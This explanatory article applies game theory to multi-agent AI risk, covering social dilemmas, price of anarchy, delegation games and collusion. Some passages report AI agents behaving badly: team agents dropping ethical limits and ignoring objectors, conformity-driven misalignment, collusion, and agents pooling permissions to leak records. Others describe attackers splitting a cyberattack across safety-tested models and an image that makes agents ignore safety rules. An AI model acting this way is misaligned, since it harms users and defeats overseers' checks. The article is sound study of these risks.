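# Game theory and the risks of interaction among AI systems and people

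## What does it mean to treat AI systems and people as players in a game?

Game theory is the branch of applied mathematics that studies situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It began in economics and later spread to political science, psychology and biology. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to driverless cars that meet on the road, software that negotiates with other software, and companies and states racing to build stronger AI systems. A player is any person, firm, state or AI agent whose choice affects the result. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal. Most of today's agents run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more text.

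A video from Austin, Texas, that circulated in October 2026 shows the kind of situation game theory studies. Three driverless taxis, from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, face each other in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, called it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier ones between two cars. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Tesla backed up to make room and then rolled forward again, without breaking the deadlock (凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026, in Chinese). Human drivers usually settle such a meeting with a glance or a wave, but each car ran its own company's software and none could send a message to a car of another make.

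With only two of the three cars, each can press on or give way. Pressing on is better if the other car is about to give way, and giving way is better if the other is about to press on. So neither can choose well without predicting what the other will do, and the other's choice depends on a prediction too. A camera can show a fallen tree in the road, but sharper cameras would not help much here, because the other car's next move may depend on what it expects this one to do.

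### The basic terms

One small table is enough to define most of the vocabulary. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, a collection of 1,535 written scenarios for testing language models, describe two rival AI platforms. Marketers and political groups want to use both platforms for mass persuasion, which brings in money and does social harm. Each platform must restrict such uses or loosen its rules, without knowing what the other will do. A platform does best if it loosens alone and takes the customers, and worst if it restricts alone and loses them. Both would rather restrict together than loosen together, since scandals and heavy regulation follow if both loosen. With the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 for that ranking, the game looks like this (the row platform's number comes first in each cell):

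| | Column platform restricts | Column platform loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Row platform restricts | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row platform loosens | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are payoffs. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for one player, by that player's own goals. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every situation that may come up. In a game where both players move once, at the same time, a strategy is a choice of row or column.

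A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other does. If the column platform restricts, the row platform gets 3 from restricting and 5 from loosening. If the column platform loosens, the row platform gets 0 from restricting and 1 from loosening. Loosening is the best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, one that gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The column platform faces the same payoffs, so both loosen and each gets 1.

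That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A platform that switched to restricting alone would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium. When both platforms restrict, either one can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by loosening, and when only one restricts, that platform can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by loosening.

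The equilibrium is also Pareto-inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. Here, both players would do better in the cell where each gets 3. An outcome can be Pareto-efficient without being fair. The outcome of 5 and 0 is efficient because every other outcome would leave the player who gets 5 worse off.

Social welfare measures how good an outcome is for all players together, usually as the sum of their payoffs. It is 6 if both restrict, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. This sum leaves out everyone who isn't a player, including the voters being persuaded, so the best outcome for the players can still be bad for the world.

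This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. The two options are usually called "cooperate" (here, restrict) and "defect" (here, loosen). The game is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

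The dominant strategy and the equilibrium depend only on the order of the payoffs. If the 5 were 50, both platforms would still loosen. But the welfare ranking would change, because one-sided loosening would then add up to 50, far above the 6 for mutual restraint. Mutual restraint has the highest total only when twice its payoff to each player exceeds the sum of the best and worst payoffs, as 6 exceeds 5 in the original table. Adding payoffs also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players, which cannot be determined from the table.

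### Four other games

Rearranging the payoffs changes the problem the players face. The next table compares the prisoner's dilemma with four other standard games. Bold type marks the Nash equilibria in which no player randomises.

| Game | Option A / option B | Both A | Row A, column B | Row B, column A | Both B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate / defect | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | **1, 1** |
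| Chicken | give way / press on | 3, 3 | **1, 5** | **5, 1** | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | joint project / safe option | **5, 5** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | **3, 3** |
| Battle of the Sexes | row's favourite / column's favourite | **5, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **3, 5** |
| Coordination | left / right | **5, 5** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **5, 5** |

The game in the Austin street is roughly Chicken. Each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst: press on alone, both give way, give way alone, both press on. Giving way is now the better reply if the other player presses on (a payoff of 1 rather than 0), and pressing on is better if the other gives way, so no strategy is dominant. There are two equilibria. In each, one car goes first and the other gives way, and each car prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first.

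Players can also choose at random between their options, which is called a mixed strategy. Suppose the other car presses on with probability *q*. Pressing on then has an average payoff of 5(1 − *q*), and giving way has an average payoff of 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. The two are equal when *q* is 2/3. If both cars press on with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing its odds, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. The cars clash 4 times in 9, and each gets an average payoff of 5/3, compared with 3 if both give way. On the real street there were three cars, and the one that backed up did not clear the way, an outcome the table doesn't include.

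A rule that the car going uphill has priority would settle which car goes first. This is an example of a mechanism, a rule or institution that changes the players' incentives.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Sharing the stag pays each hunter 5, catching a hare pays 3, and hunting the stag alone pays 0. (In some versions, the payoff for a hare depends on what the other hunter does.) Cobben and colleagues connect this game with the adoption of safe practices. For instance, two AI developers might agree to test strictly before release, which earns public trust only if both do it. With the same payoffs, a developer who expects the other to keep the agreement does better by keeping it too, since that pays 5 rather than 3. But strict testing pays on average 5 times the probability that the other developer also does it, so it beats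 a certain 3 only when that probability is above 60%. Two developers who both want to test strictly may therefore not do so, because each is unsure of the other.

Battle of the Sexes is named after a textbook couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Each player does best when they match on that player's favourite, second best when they match on the other's, and worst when they fail to match. Two companies whose AI agents need a common message format are in this position if each wants its own format to become the standard. In pure Coordination, the players' preferences don't conflict, because all matches are equally good and all mismatches equally bad. Two driverless cars pulling over for an ambulance need only choose compatible sides, but they can still fail to do so because the payoffs give them no reason to prefer left or right.

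Deciding which game fits a real situation takes judgement. Cobben and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, sort 1,612 entries from a public catalogue of AI risks. It classed 604 of them, or 37.5%, as real strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each of those to three games on average. The researchers had told the model to be generous about fit, so the average partly reflects that instruction. But the overlap is plausible, because a small change in payoffs can turn one game into another. The two developers in the Stag Hunt, for example, are in a prisoner's dilemma as soon as skipping the tests while the other runs them gives a developer a better result than testing together.

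### Shared and opposed goals

Games can also be sorted more coarsely by how far the players want the same thing. In a common-interest game, such as pure Coordination, their goals are identical. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient and the players can't both gain by cooperating. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive, and they include the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes. Strictly speaking, the Stag Hunt is also mixed-motive, because both hunters rank the joint catch first but disagree about the outcomes in which only one of them goes after the stag.

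Two agents who want the same prize have opposed interests if only one can win it, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. A common-interest game requires players with identical goals, like members of a team that wins or loses together. People seldom have identical goals (even teammates care who scores), but a company can give ten copies of an AI agent exactly the same goal.

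Pure opposition is rare too. If each player ranks the four outcomes of a two-by-two game without ties, there are 144 distinct games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) shows that in the overwhelming majority of these, the players have some interest in common. Pure opposition is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third. Counting types of games doesn't measure how often each occurs in life, but even in wars and price wars, both sides would normally prefer to reach the same settlement without fighting.

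### Principals, agents and what a payoff can mean

Many AI agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies that already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts but are still deciding how much authority to give them. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a one-week marketplace for employees of its San Francisco office, where agents using its Claude models negotiated and made deals for both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style their agent should negotiate.

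Such a market contains two different relationships. The first is between an employee and the agent, where the alignment problem is whether the agent pursues the employee's goals. The second is between the parties to the sale, whose interests differ even if their agents are loyal. Dafoe and colleagues call the first a "vertical" coordination problem and the second a "horizontal" one. Game theory mostly addresses horizontal problems and takes the players' goals as given. If alignment succeeds, a person and their agent have a common interest, and an analyst can treat them as a single player. If it fails, the agent is a separate player, and a sale between two people has four players. Two agents running on the same model still don't count as one player, because each has a different client.

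The simplest way to define the payoff when a language model makes the choice is to use the payoff of its principal, the party it acts for. If a seller would sell a bicycle for anything above $60 and the agent gets $80, the payoff is $20, regardless of how the agent works internally.

A model's payoffs could also be defined as the score that developers used to reward it during training, but a deployed model need not be pursuing that score. Another option is to infer payoffs from behaviour. If a system's choices among gambles are consistent enough, it acts as if it were maximising the average of some set of numbers, and those numbers can serve as its payoffs whatever happens inside the system. Language models may not be that consistent.

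In experiments, researchers often assign the payoffs themselves. Each scenario in *GT-HarmBench* has numerical payoffs between −10 and 10, which GPT-5.1 generated along with the story. In the main version of the test, the model reads the story without the numbers and recommends an action to, say, a defence minister. The payoffs are the minister's, and the experiment gives the model no interests of its own, so a model that recommends restraint has not necessarily misjudged its own interests.

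Payoffs need not be selfish, either. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side. An agent built on that model would give some weight to the other party's result. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma above adds half of the other's payoff to its own. Defecting against a cooperator still yields 5, but mutual cooperation now yields 4.5, cooperating against a defector 2.5, and mutual defection 1.5, which is the order of payoffs in Chicken. Cooperation becomes the dominant strategy only when the weight exceeds two thirds. Moderately considerate agents would therefore still face a strategic problem, though a different one from their principals' original problem.

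### A short history

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Its best-understood part was zero-sum games between two players, in which a player can compute a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Mixed-motive games generally lack a comparable guarantee. Around 1950 John Nash introduced an equilibrium concept that covers them, and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof does not show which equilibrium the players will reach when there are several, or whether it will be a good one.

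The prisoner's dilemma dates from the same year. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The two often cooperated. Nash remarked that playing a hundred rounds is a different game from playing one, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Computer programs became players decades later, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics to submit programs to a tournament of the repeated game. The winning program, which was four lines long, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

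Meanwhile, computer scientists developed their own field, multi-agent systems research. According to Dafoe and colleagues, its early work in the 1970s and 1980s used computers to simulate groups of interacting agents. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers shifted their focus to practical problems such as auctions, negotiation and disaster response, and later to agents that learn how to deal with one another. The famous successes of machine learning, though, were in chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft II, which are all zero-sum games.

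Dafoe and colleagues thought this emphasis was misplaced and tried to measure it by sorting papers with keywords, a method they called rough. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They proposed a field called Cooperative AI to study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare.

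In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues turned from the skills that agents need to how groups of agents fail. They sort these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as between sellers who should compete, and they say that earlier research agendas on cooperation had left it out.

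## How can agents that each work as intended cause harm together?

Suppose the two rival platforms from the prisoner's dilemma above each leave the decision about mass persuasion to an AI agent. Each agent's only instruction is to get the best result for its company. Both know the payoffs, and neither has a hidden aim. Loosening the rules is still the dominant strategy, so both agents loosen them. Each company gets 1, for a total of 2, when the total could have been 6.

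An engineer who checked either agent's logs would find no error. If only one agent had disobeyed its instructions and restricted, its company would have received 0 instead of 1. The two choices together caused the loss of 4 points, so making either agent more obedient would not recover them.

Two executives deciding for themselves would face the same payoffs, so delegating to agents doesn't create the problem. But scruples might hold an executive back, and an agent told only to maximise the company's result has none unless somebody builds them in.

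Whether aligned agents escape the dilemma therefore depends on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues use a thin sense, in which an aligned agent acts on the values and preferences of its principal. They note that some writers use a thicker sense, in which the agent's conduct must also be good. Agents that were good in the sense of maximising the sum of both payoffs would escape the dilemma, because restricting raises that sum from 5 to 6 if the other platform restricts, and from 2 to 5 if it doesn't.

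But each company also chooses which kind of agent to deploy. A loyal agent that meets a public-spirited one earns 5 for its company and leaves the other company with 0. Two public-spirited agents earn 3 each, and two loyal ones earn 1 each. These are the payoffs in the original table, so the companies again face a prisoner's dilemma, this time over which kind of agent to deploy.

### The price of anarchy

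The price of anarchy measures how much is lost when players choose separately, by comparing a game's worst Nash equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. In games about costs, it is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means separate choices lose nothing. In games about payoffs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, so the two platforms have a price of anarchy of 6/2, or 3.

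The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel from a suburb to a railway station by one of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. Suppose every driver has a navigation agent that picks the faster road. The narrow road is faster as long as anyone stays off it, so all the drivers end up on it and the trip takes an hour.

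If a planner sent a share *x* of the drivers down the narrow road, the average time would be *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1, or 1 − *x* + *x*². This is lowest when *x* is 1/2, at 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Under the plan, half the drivers still take an hour and the other half take thirty minutes, so nobody is worse off than before. But the plan fails if drivers choose separately, because a driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. Each driver who joins the narrow road slows down everyone already on it, and no navigation agent accounts for the delay it causes other people.

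*Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any road network in which delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. The limit rises to 5/2 when there are few enough players for each one's choice to matter. These limits are fairly reassuring, but they depend on delays rising in a straight line. If the narrow road instead takes *x*¹⁰ hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then clogs. All the drivers still choose it and take an hour, while a planner who diverted about 21% of them could cut the average to 17 minutes. The ratio grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

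Adding a road can even make everyone's trip slower. In one example, two routes lead to the station. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes one hour. The stretches come in opposite order on the two routes. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 90 minutes. Engineers then join the midpoints of the routes with a link that takes no time to cross, so drivers can use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. Since a narrow stretch never takes more than an hour, every driver's agent recommends this. Both narrow stretches fill up, and the trip takes two hours. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968. It shows that giving every agent a useful new option can leave all of their principals worse off.

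### Delegation games

In these examples the agents have exactly the goals of the people they serve. Real agents may pursue different goals or lack skill, as well as deal badly with one another, and it helps to tell these faults apart. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a model for doing so. A delegation game has several principals with one agent each, and only the agents act. Every outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals.

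In their example, two driverless cars each choose between the motorway and a road along the beach. The payoffs are as follows, with the first car or passenger listed first:

| Routes chosen | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First takes the motorway, second the beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First takes the beach road, second the motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
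| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The motorway is the dominant strategy for each car, by the car's own payoffs. So both take it, and the passengers get 2 + 3 = 5. They could have had 10 if the first car had gone by the beach. The difference of 5 is the principals' welfare regret, which is the best total the principals could have had minus the total they get. (Sourbut and colleagues define it with averages, which only changes the scale.)

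The problem is that the first car's goals differ from those of its passenger, who likes the view. If each car had its passenger's payoffs, the first car would never do worse by taking the beach road, and the second would never do worse by taking the motorway. Together, those choices give the passengers the full 10.

If the passengers instead want exactly what the cars want, the first column of payoffs is theirs too, and each car serves its passenger perfectly. Both cars still take the motorway, so the total payoff is 6 when 8 was possible. The regret of 2 comes entirely from a failure to cooperate.

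Sourbut and colleagues call the relationship between an agent and its principal control, and the relationship among the agents cooperation. They split each into alignment (whether the goals are similar) and capabilities (how well the agents pursue them). That gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's: 1 if identical, 0 if opposite | How much of the attainable payoff the agent secures, given what the others do |
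| **Cooperation** | How close each agent's preferences are to those of the group as a whole: 1 if all the agents want the same | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total |

They prove that any three of these can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value, so a perfect score for control gives no information about cooperation.

Their starkest result is that regret can be arbitrarily high in a game's only equilibrium even though every principal has perfect control. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma with extreme payoffs, such as these:

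| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| First agent defects | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gains exactly one point by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, and their principals get 1 each instead of 99, or 2 in total instead of 198. The regret of 196 is 98% of the difference between the total if everyone got their best payoff (100 each) and the total if everyone got their worst (0 each). If the payoffs of 99 and 1 are changed to 99.9 and 0.1, the regret rises to 99.8% of that difference, and payoffs still closer to 100 and 0 bring it as close to 100% as we like. This example proves that such games exist, but it doesn't show how often real agents play them.

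Even agents with nearly the same goals can reach an outcome that is bad for both, as Sourbut and colleagues show with a game called the traveller's dilemma. In a common version, an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner's agent claims a whole number of dollars between 2 and 100. The airline pays both owners the lower of the two claims, then adds $2 for whoever claimed less and takes $2 from whoever claimed more. The two payouts never differ by more than $4, so the agents want almost the same thing. If both claim $100, both get $100. But an agent that expects the other to claim $100 can get $101 by claiming $99. The other agent can then do better by claiming $98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, in which both claim $2.

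In the version that Sourbut and colleagues use, adding more possible claims brings the agents' goals ever closer to identical while the regret approaches its maximum. But this result holds only if the agents keep undercutting each other down to the lowest claim. Two agents that both stopped at $95 would get $95 each, so the result's practical importance depends on how far real agents carry such reasoning.

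Small errors can do similar damage. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any error rate, however small, there is a game in which both agents end up close to the worst outcome, even though each does nearly as well as it could given the other's mistake. They add that in many games, small errors do much less harm.

They also give an upper limit on regret. When the agents share their principals' payoffs exactly and make no individual mistakes, the limit is

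(1 − collective capabilities) × (best total − total at the worst equilibrium).

For the two platforms, the second factor is 6 − 2 = 4. Agents with no collective capabilities may lose all 4 points, and agents that score 0.5 lose at most 2.

Sourbut and colleagues argue that agents can differ in cooperative skill even though defecting is always the better reply in a true prisoner's dilemma, because agents with better cooperative abilities would not have ended up in one. For instance, two agents that can sign an enforceable contract are playing a different game. The measure records how much the agents achieve by such means, but not how to provide them.

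Even if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences, and the agents are perfectly capable both individually and collectively, the principals may not get the highest total payoff. They are guaranteed only a Pareto-efficient outcome. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it much more weight in the sum of the agents' payoffs. Agents that together maximise this sum may therefore favour one principal over another in a way that maximising the principals' own total would not.

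To check the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games of about ten outcomes each, held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals did better as any of the measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Random games are a poor guide to the situations real agents will face.

A finding about measurement may matter more in practice. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate from samples of outcomes and payoffs, but capabilities were much harder. Developers who test only one model at a time can't tell how well the models would do together.

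### Capabilities that combine

Agents can also be dangerous together when their goals don't clash. Imagine an office with two AI agents. One can read customers' private records but has no connection to the outside. The other can send email to anyone but can't open the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can do it together if the first agent passes the records to the second.

Spera (2026) proved this as a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The model has a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each specifying which capabilities together produce a new one. An agent starts with some capabilities, gains new ones from every rule whose conditions it meets, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the final set contains no forbidden capability.

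The proof that two safe agents can be unsafe together needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and the forbidden *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. The first agent has only *u*₁ and the second has only *u*₂, so the rule doesn't apply to either alone and each is safe. If they pool their capabilities, the rule applies and yields *f*.

The pair can reach more than either agent alone only because the rule joins its conditions with "and". If each rule had a single condition, the pair could reach only what one agent or the other could already reach alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

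Spera presents the proof's shortness as a strength and acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine minor permissions into major ones. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found joint conditions in 42.6% of them. These were ordinary tasks such as trip planning, where a system needs both flight and hotel results before it can work out the best combined price. The figure shows that AI systems often need several capabilities at once, but it does not measure how often the result is something forbidden.

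This result concerns capabilities, not incentives. The agents in the proof have no payoffs and make no choices, so the theorem doesn't establish whether they would ever combine their capabilities. Someone else may combine them instead. Hammond and colleagues describe how a person could break a cyberattack into steps and give each step to a different model that had passed its safety tests. In game theory terms, the attacker is a player with several tools, and the models need not be players.

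The remedy is also different. An inspector should check the group's pooled capabilities rather than each member's, because Spera proves that a group is unsafe exactly when its pool includes one of the smallest unsafe combinations. Finding all of those combinations is computationally hard in general, but an inspector who has the list can check each new group quickly. The inspector also has to know every rule and which agents might work together. A company that owns only one of the agents often won't know which others it might work with.

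### Which risks are truly multi-agent?

Hammond and colleagues exclude from their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. They therefore leave out the alignment of individual systems, though they stress that it matters.

A risk isn't multi-agent just because other parties are present. A purchasing agent that misreads its instructions and orders a thousand chairs instead of ten could make the same mistake with any seller. The two platforms pass the test, because a platform with no rival has no customers to lose by restricting. Pigou's traffic jam also passes, because a lone driver on the narrow road would arrive almost at once.

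The leaked records are harder to classify. One agent with both permissions could also leak them, so the harm doesn't require two agents. But an inspector would see the danger when looking at that one agent and miss it when looking at the two agents separately. Whether the case passes depends on whether "in the same way" refers to the harm or to how it gets past the checks.

Researchers can apply the test by giving the same task to a single model and to a team of its copies. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on US enforcement cases. One of these was to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the team version, copies of the model played managers, specialists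 and interns who emailed one another. In the solo version, one copy received the list of roles and simulated the discussion before writing its report.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals than the solo model but followed the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, less closely. On the consulting jobs, their ethics score was 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because the solo model refused jobs more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. The gap was still 2.27 points when all refusals were excluded.

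The agents in a team all worked towards the same goal, so they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the division of labour, since agents that handled only a narrow part of the problem tended to lose sight of ethical limits on the whole problem. Agents that objected had little effect because the others stopped emailing them and carried on. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, the models date from 2025, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way.

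Groups can also change which positions their members endorse. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents that pass safety tests alone can settle on positions opposite to their own preferences under pressure from a majority. On one topic, the researchers changed the group's position by adding 35 stubborn agents, and the group kept the new position after those agents were removed.

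The two experiments are evidence that good results in individual tests don't carry over to groups, but neither shows that perfectly aligned agents go wrong when they interact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which reviews work of this kind, points out that no study has established that its agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. They may already have had a weakness that only appeared when they interacted with other agents. The support for the stronger claim, that even perfectly loyal agents can cause harm together, is mathematical.

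### Could the group count as one agent?

Someone might object that any group of agents is really one large agent. The two platforms would then be a single badly aligned system, and multi-agent risk would be no different from the alignment problem.

If one principal owns all the agents, gives them the same goal and can direct them centrally, there is little reason to model them as separate players. For example, a taxi company that owned every car on Pigou's two roads and wanted only to minimise total travel time would send half of them down each road.

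A central controller isn't always necessary. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have identical preferences and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying. Spera's check on groups also treats each group as a single agent, pooling its members' capabilities before looking for danger. Even so, a company may prefer separate agents, because a single agent running everything can be too complex to manage, and if it fails, no other agent can take over.

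Treating the agents as one large agent doesn't work when they have different principals, because someone has to say what the large agent wants. If it wanted the highest total payoff, both platforms would restrict, and they don't. Hammond and colleagues suggest ascribing a goal to a group only where this helps to predict what the group does. It makes sense to describe a termite colony as trying to build a mound, even though no single termite has that goal. But the two platforms end up in an outcome that both companies rank below another one open to them, so a goal built from the companies' interests predicts the wrong result. Calling the pair an incompetent agent wouldn't explain why it does so badly, because each part is already doing its job perfectly. An analyst would still have to look at the separate payoffs.

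Some teams already give each user their own agent. *Worse Together* (2026) studied such teams and found that the separate agents can create coordination problems that make the group's results worse. Putting one agent in charge could solve this, but if the systems developed without a common designer, there may be nobody to appoint it. Two competing companies would need a merger, a contract or a regulator to get the same effect, and any of these would change the game between them.

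## Which kinds of risk does the framing sort out?

Knowing that a failure takes more than one agent isn't enough to work out how to prevent it. Two hospital robots can block each other in a doorway, two countries' agents can escalate a trade dispute, and two shops' agents can keep prices high at their customers' expense. A fix for one of these could make another worse. For example, letting agents message each other will get the robots through the door sooner, but it may also make it easier for the shops' agents to fix prices.

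Hammond and colleagues sort such cases by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate, and whether the agents' goals are identical, partly shared or opposed:

| Agents' goals | People want cooperation | People don't want cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Partly shared | Conflict | Collusion |
| Opposed | (empty) | Collusion |

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. The hospital robots both have the goal of making every delivery, but they still get stuck. Since the best outcome is the same for both, an observer can measure the failure by how far they fall short of it.

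Agents whose goals partly differ seldom agree on which outcome is best, so conflict has to be judged by another standard. Hammond and colleagues count any Pareto-inefficient outcome among such agents as conflict, even if none of them is hostile. That includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake and the two platforms that both loosen their rules.

Conflict and miscoordination can be hard to tell apart. Each driverless taxi in the Austin street would have gained by going first, so strictly speaking the standoff was a conflict. But going first saves only a few seconds, which matters little compared with a crash or a long jam. For this reason Hammond and colleagues treat two cars on the same road as having nearly identical goals, which would make the standoff miscoordination. The remedy depends on which kind of problem it is. If the cars only need to coordinate their moves, a shared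 signal is enough, but if each is trying to go first, it may use the signal to bluff.

The empty cell is for zero-sum games, where agents have nothing to gain jointly by cooperating. Two agents dividing $100 belong there if they receive the full $100 between them in every possible outcome. If they could lose the money by quarreling, the case belongs one row up, under conflict. Two agents with exactly opposed payoffs can't both gain by colluding either, though Hammond and colleagues don't ask about goals when cooperation is unwanted.

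A payoff table can't show whether people want cooperation. The two platforms' payoffs could also describe two sellers who can keep their prices high (formerly "restrict") or undercut each other (formerly "loosen"). If both undercut, each gets 1 when each could have had 3. That is conflict by the definition above, but most people would call it a competitive market. If both keep prices high, each gets 3, and most people would call it collusion.

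The table doesn't show the difference because it leaves out the customers. Suppose they are 6 points better off when both sellers undercut than when both keep prices high. If we count them, low prices are worth 2 + 6 = 8 in total and high prices only 6, and moving to high prices no longer benefits everyone. An analyst therefore has to check who else the agents affect before deciding which failure to worry about.

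### What more capable agents would change

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems improve. Agents with the same goal have an incentive to use better communication and better predictions of one another to coordinate. Miscoordination would remain where agents can't communicate enough, for instance because they must act in a split second or keep information private.

In conflict and collusion, the agents' goals work against the outcome people want, and a more capable agent can pursue its goals more effectively. One example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. People could do this by telephone, but few would bother. If every assistant did it, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

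The part of this forecast about conflict is open to doubt. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems could find settlements that people overlook, monitor agreements or act as mediators. In the delegation games described above, the most that the principals can lose shrinks as the agents' collective capabilities grow. The risk of conflict depends heavily on whether agents learn to reach agreements as fast as they learn to get their own way. The forecast about collusion is harder to doubt, because skill at reaching agreements makes collusion easier.

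### Seven risk factors

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are outcomes. Hammond and colleagues separately list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to them:

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another doesn't | A buyer who can't check a used car turns down a good one |
| Network effects | Errors or changes spread through the connections between agents | After a language model had rewritten news articles eight times, correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
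| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favours harmful traits | A developer keeps whichever negotiating agent beats its rivals, and ends up with an aggressive one |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create a feedback loop | In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading algorithms contributed |
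| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system would have launched nuclear weapons if the country's leaders were incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Moderation programs that each just filter posts or raise engagement could together shift users' politics |
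| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents offer attackers new routes | One doctored image can spread through a network of up to a million agents and make them ignore their safety rules |

Two of these, information asymmetries and commitment, are classic subjects of game theory. The used car shows how private information blocks a deal. Suppose half the cars are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a bad one is worth $4,000 to the buyer and less to its owner. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the buyer's offer drops to $4,000 or less. Both sides would have gained from the sale of a good car at $9,000. Its owner would gladly tell the buyer that the car is good, but owners of bad cars would make the same claim.

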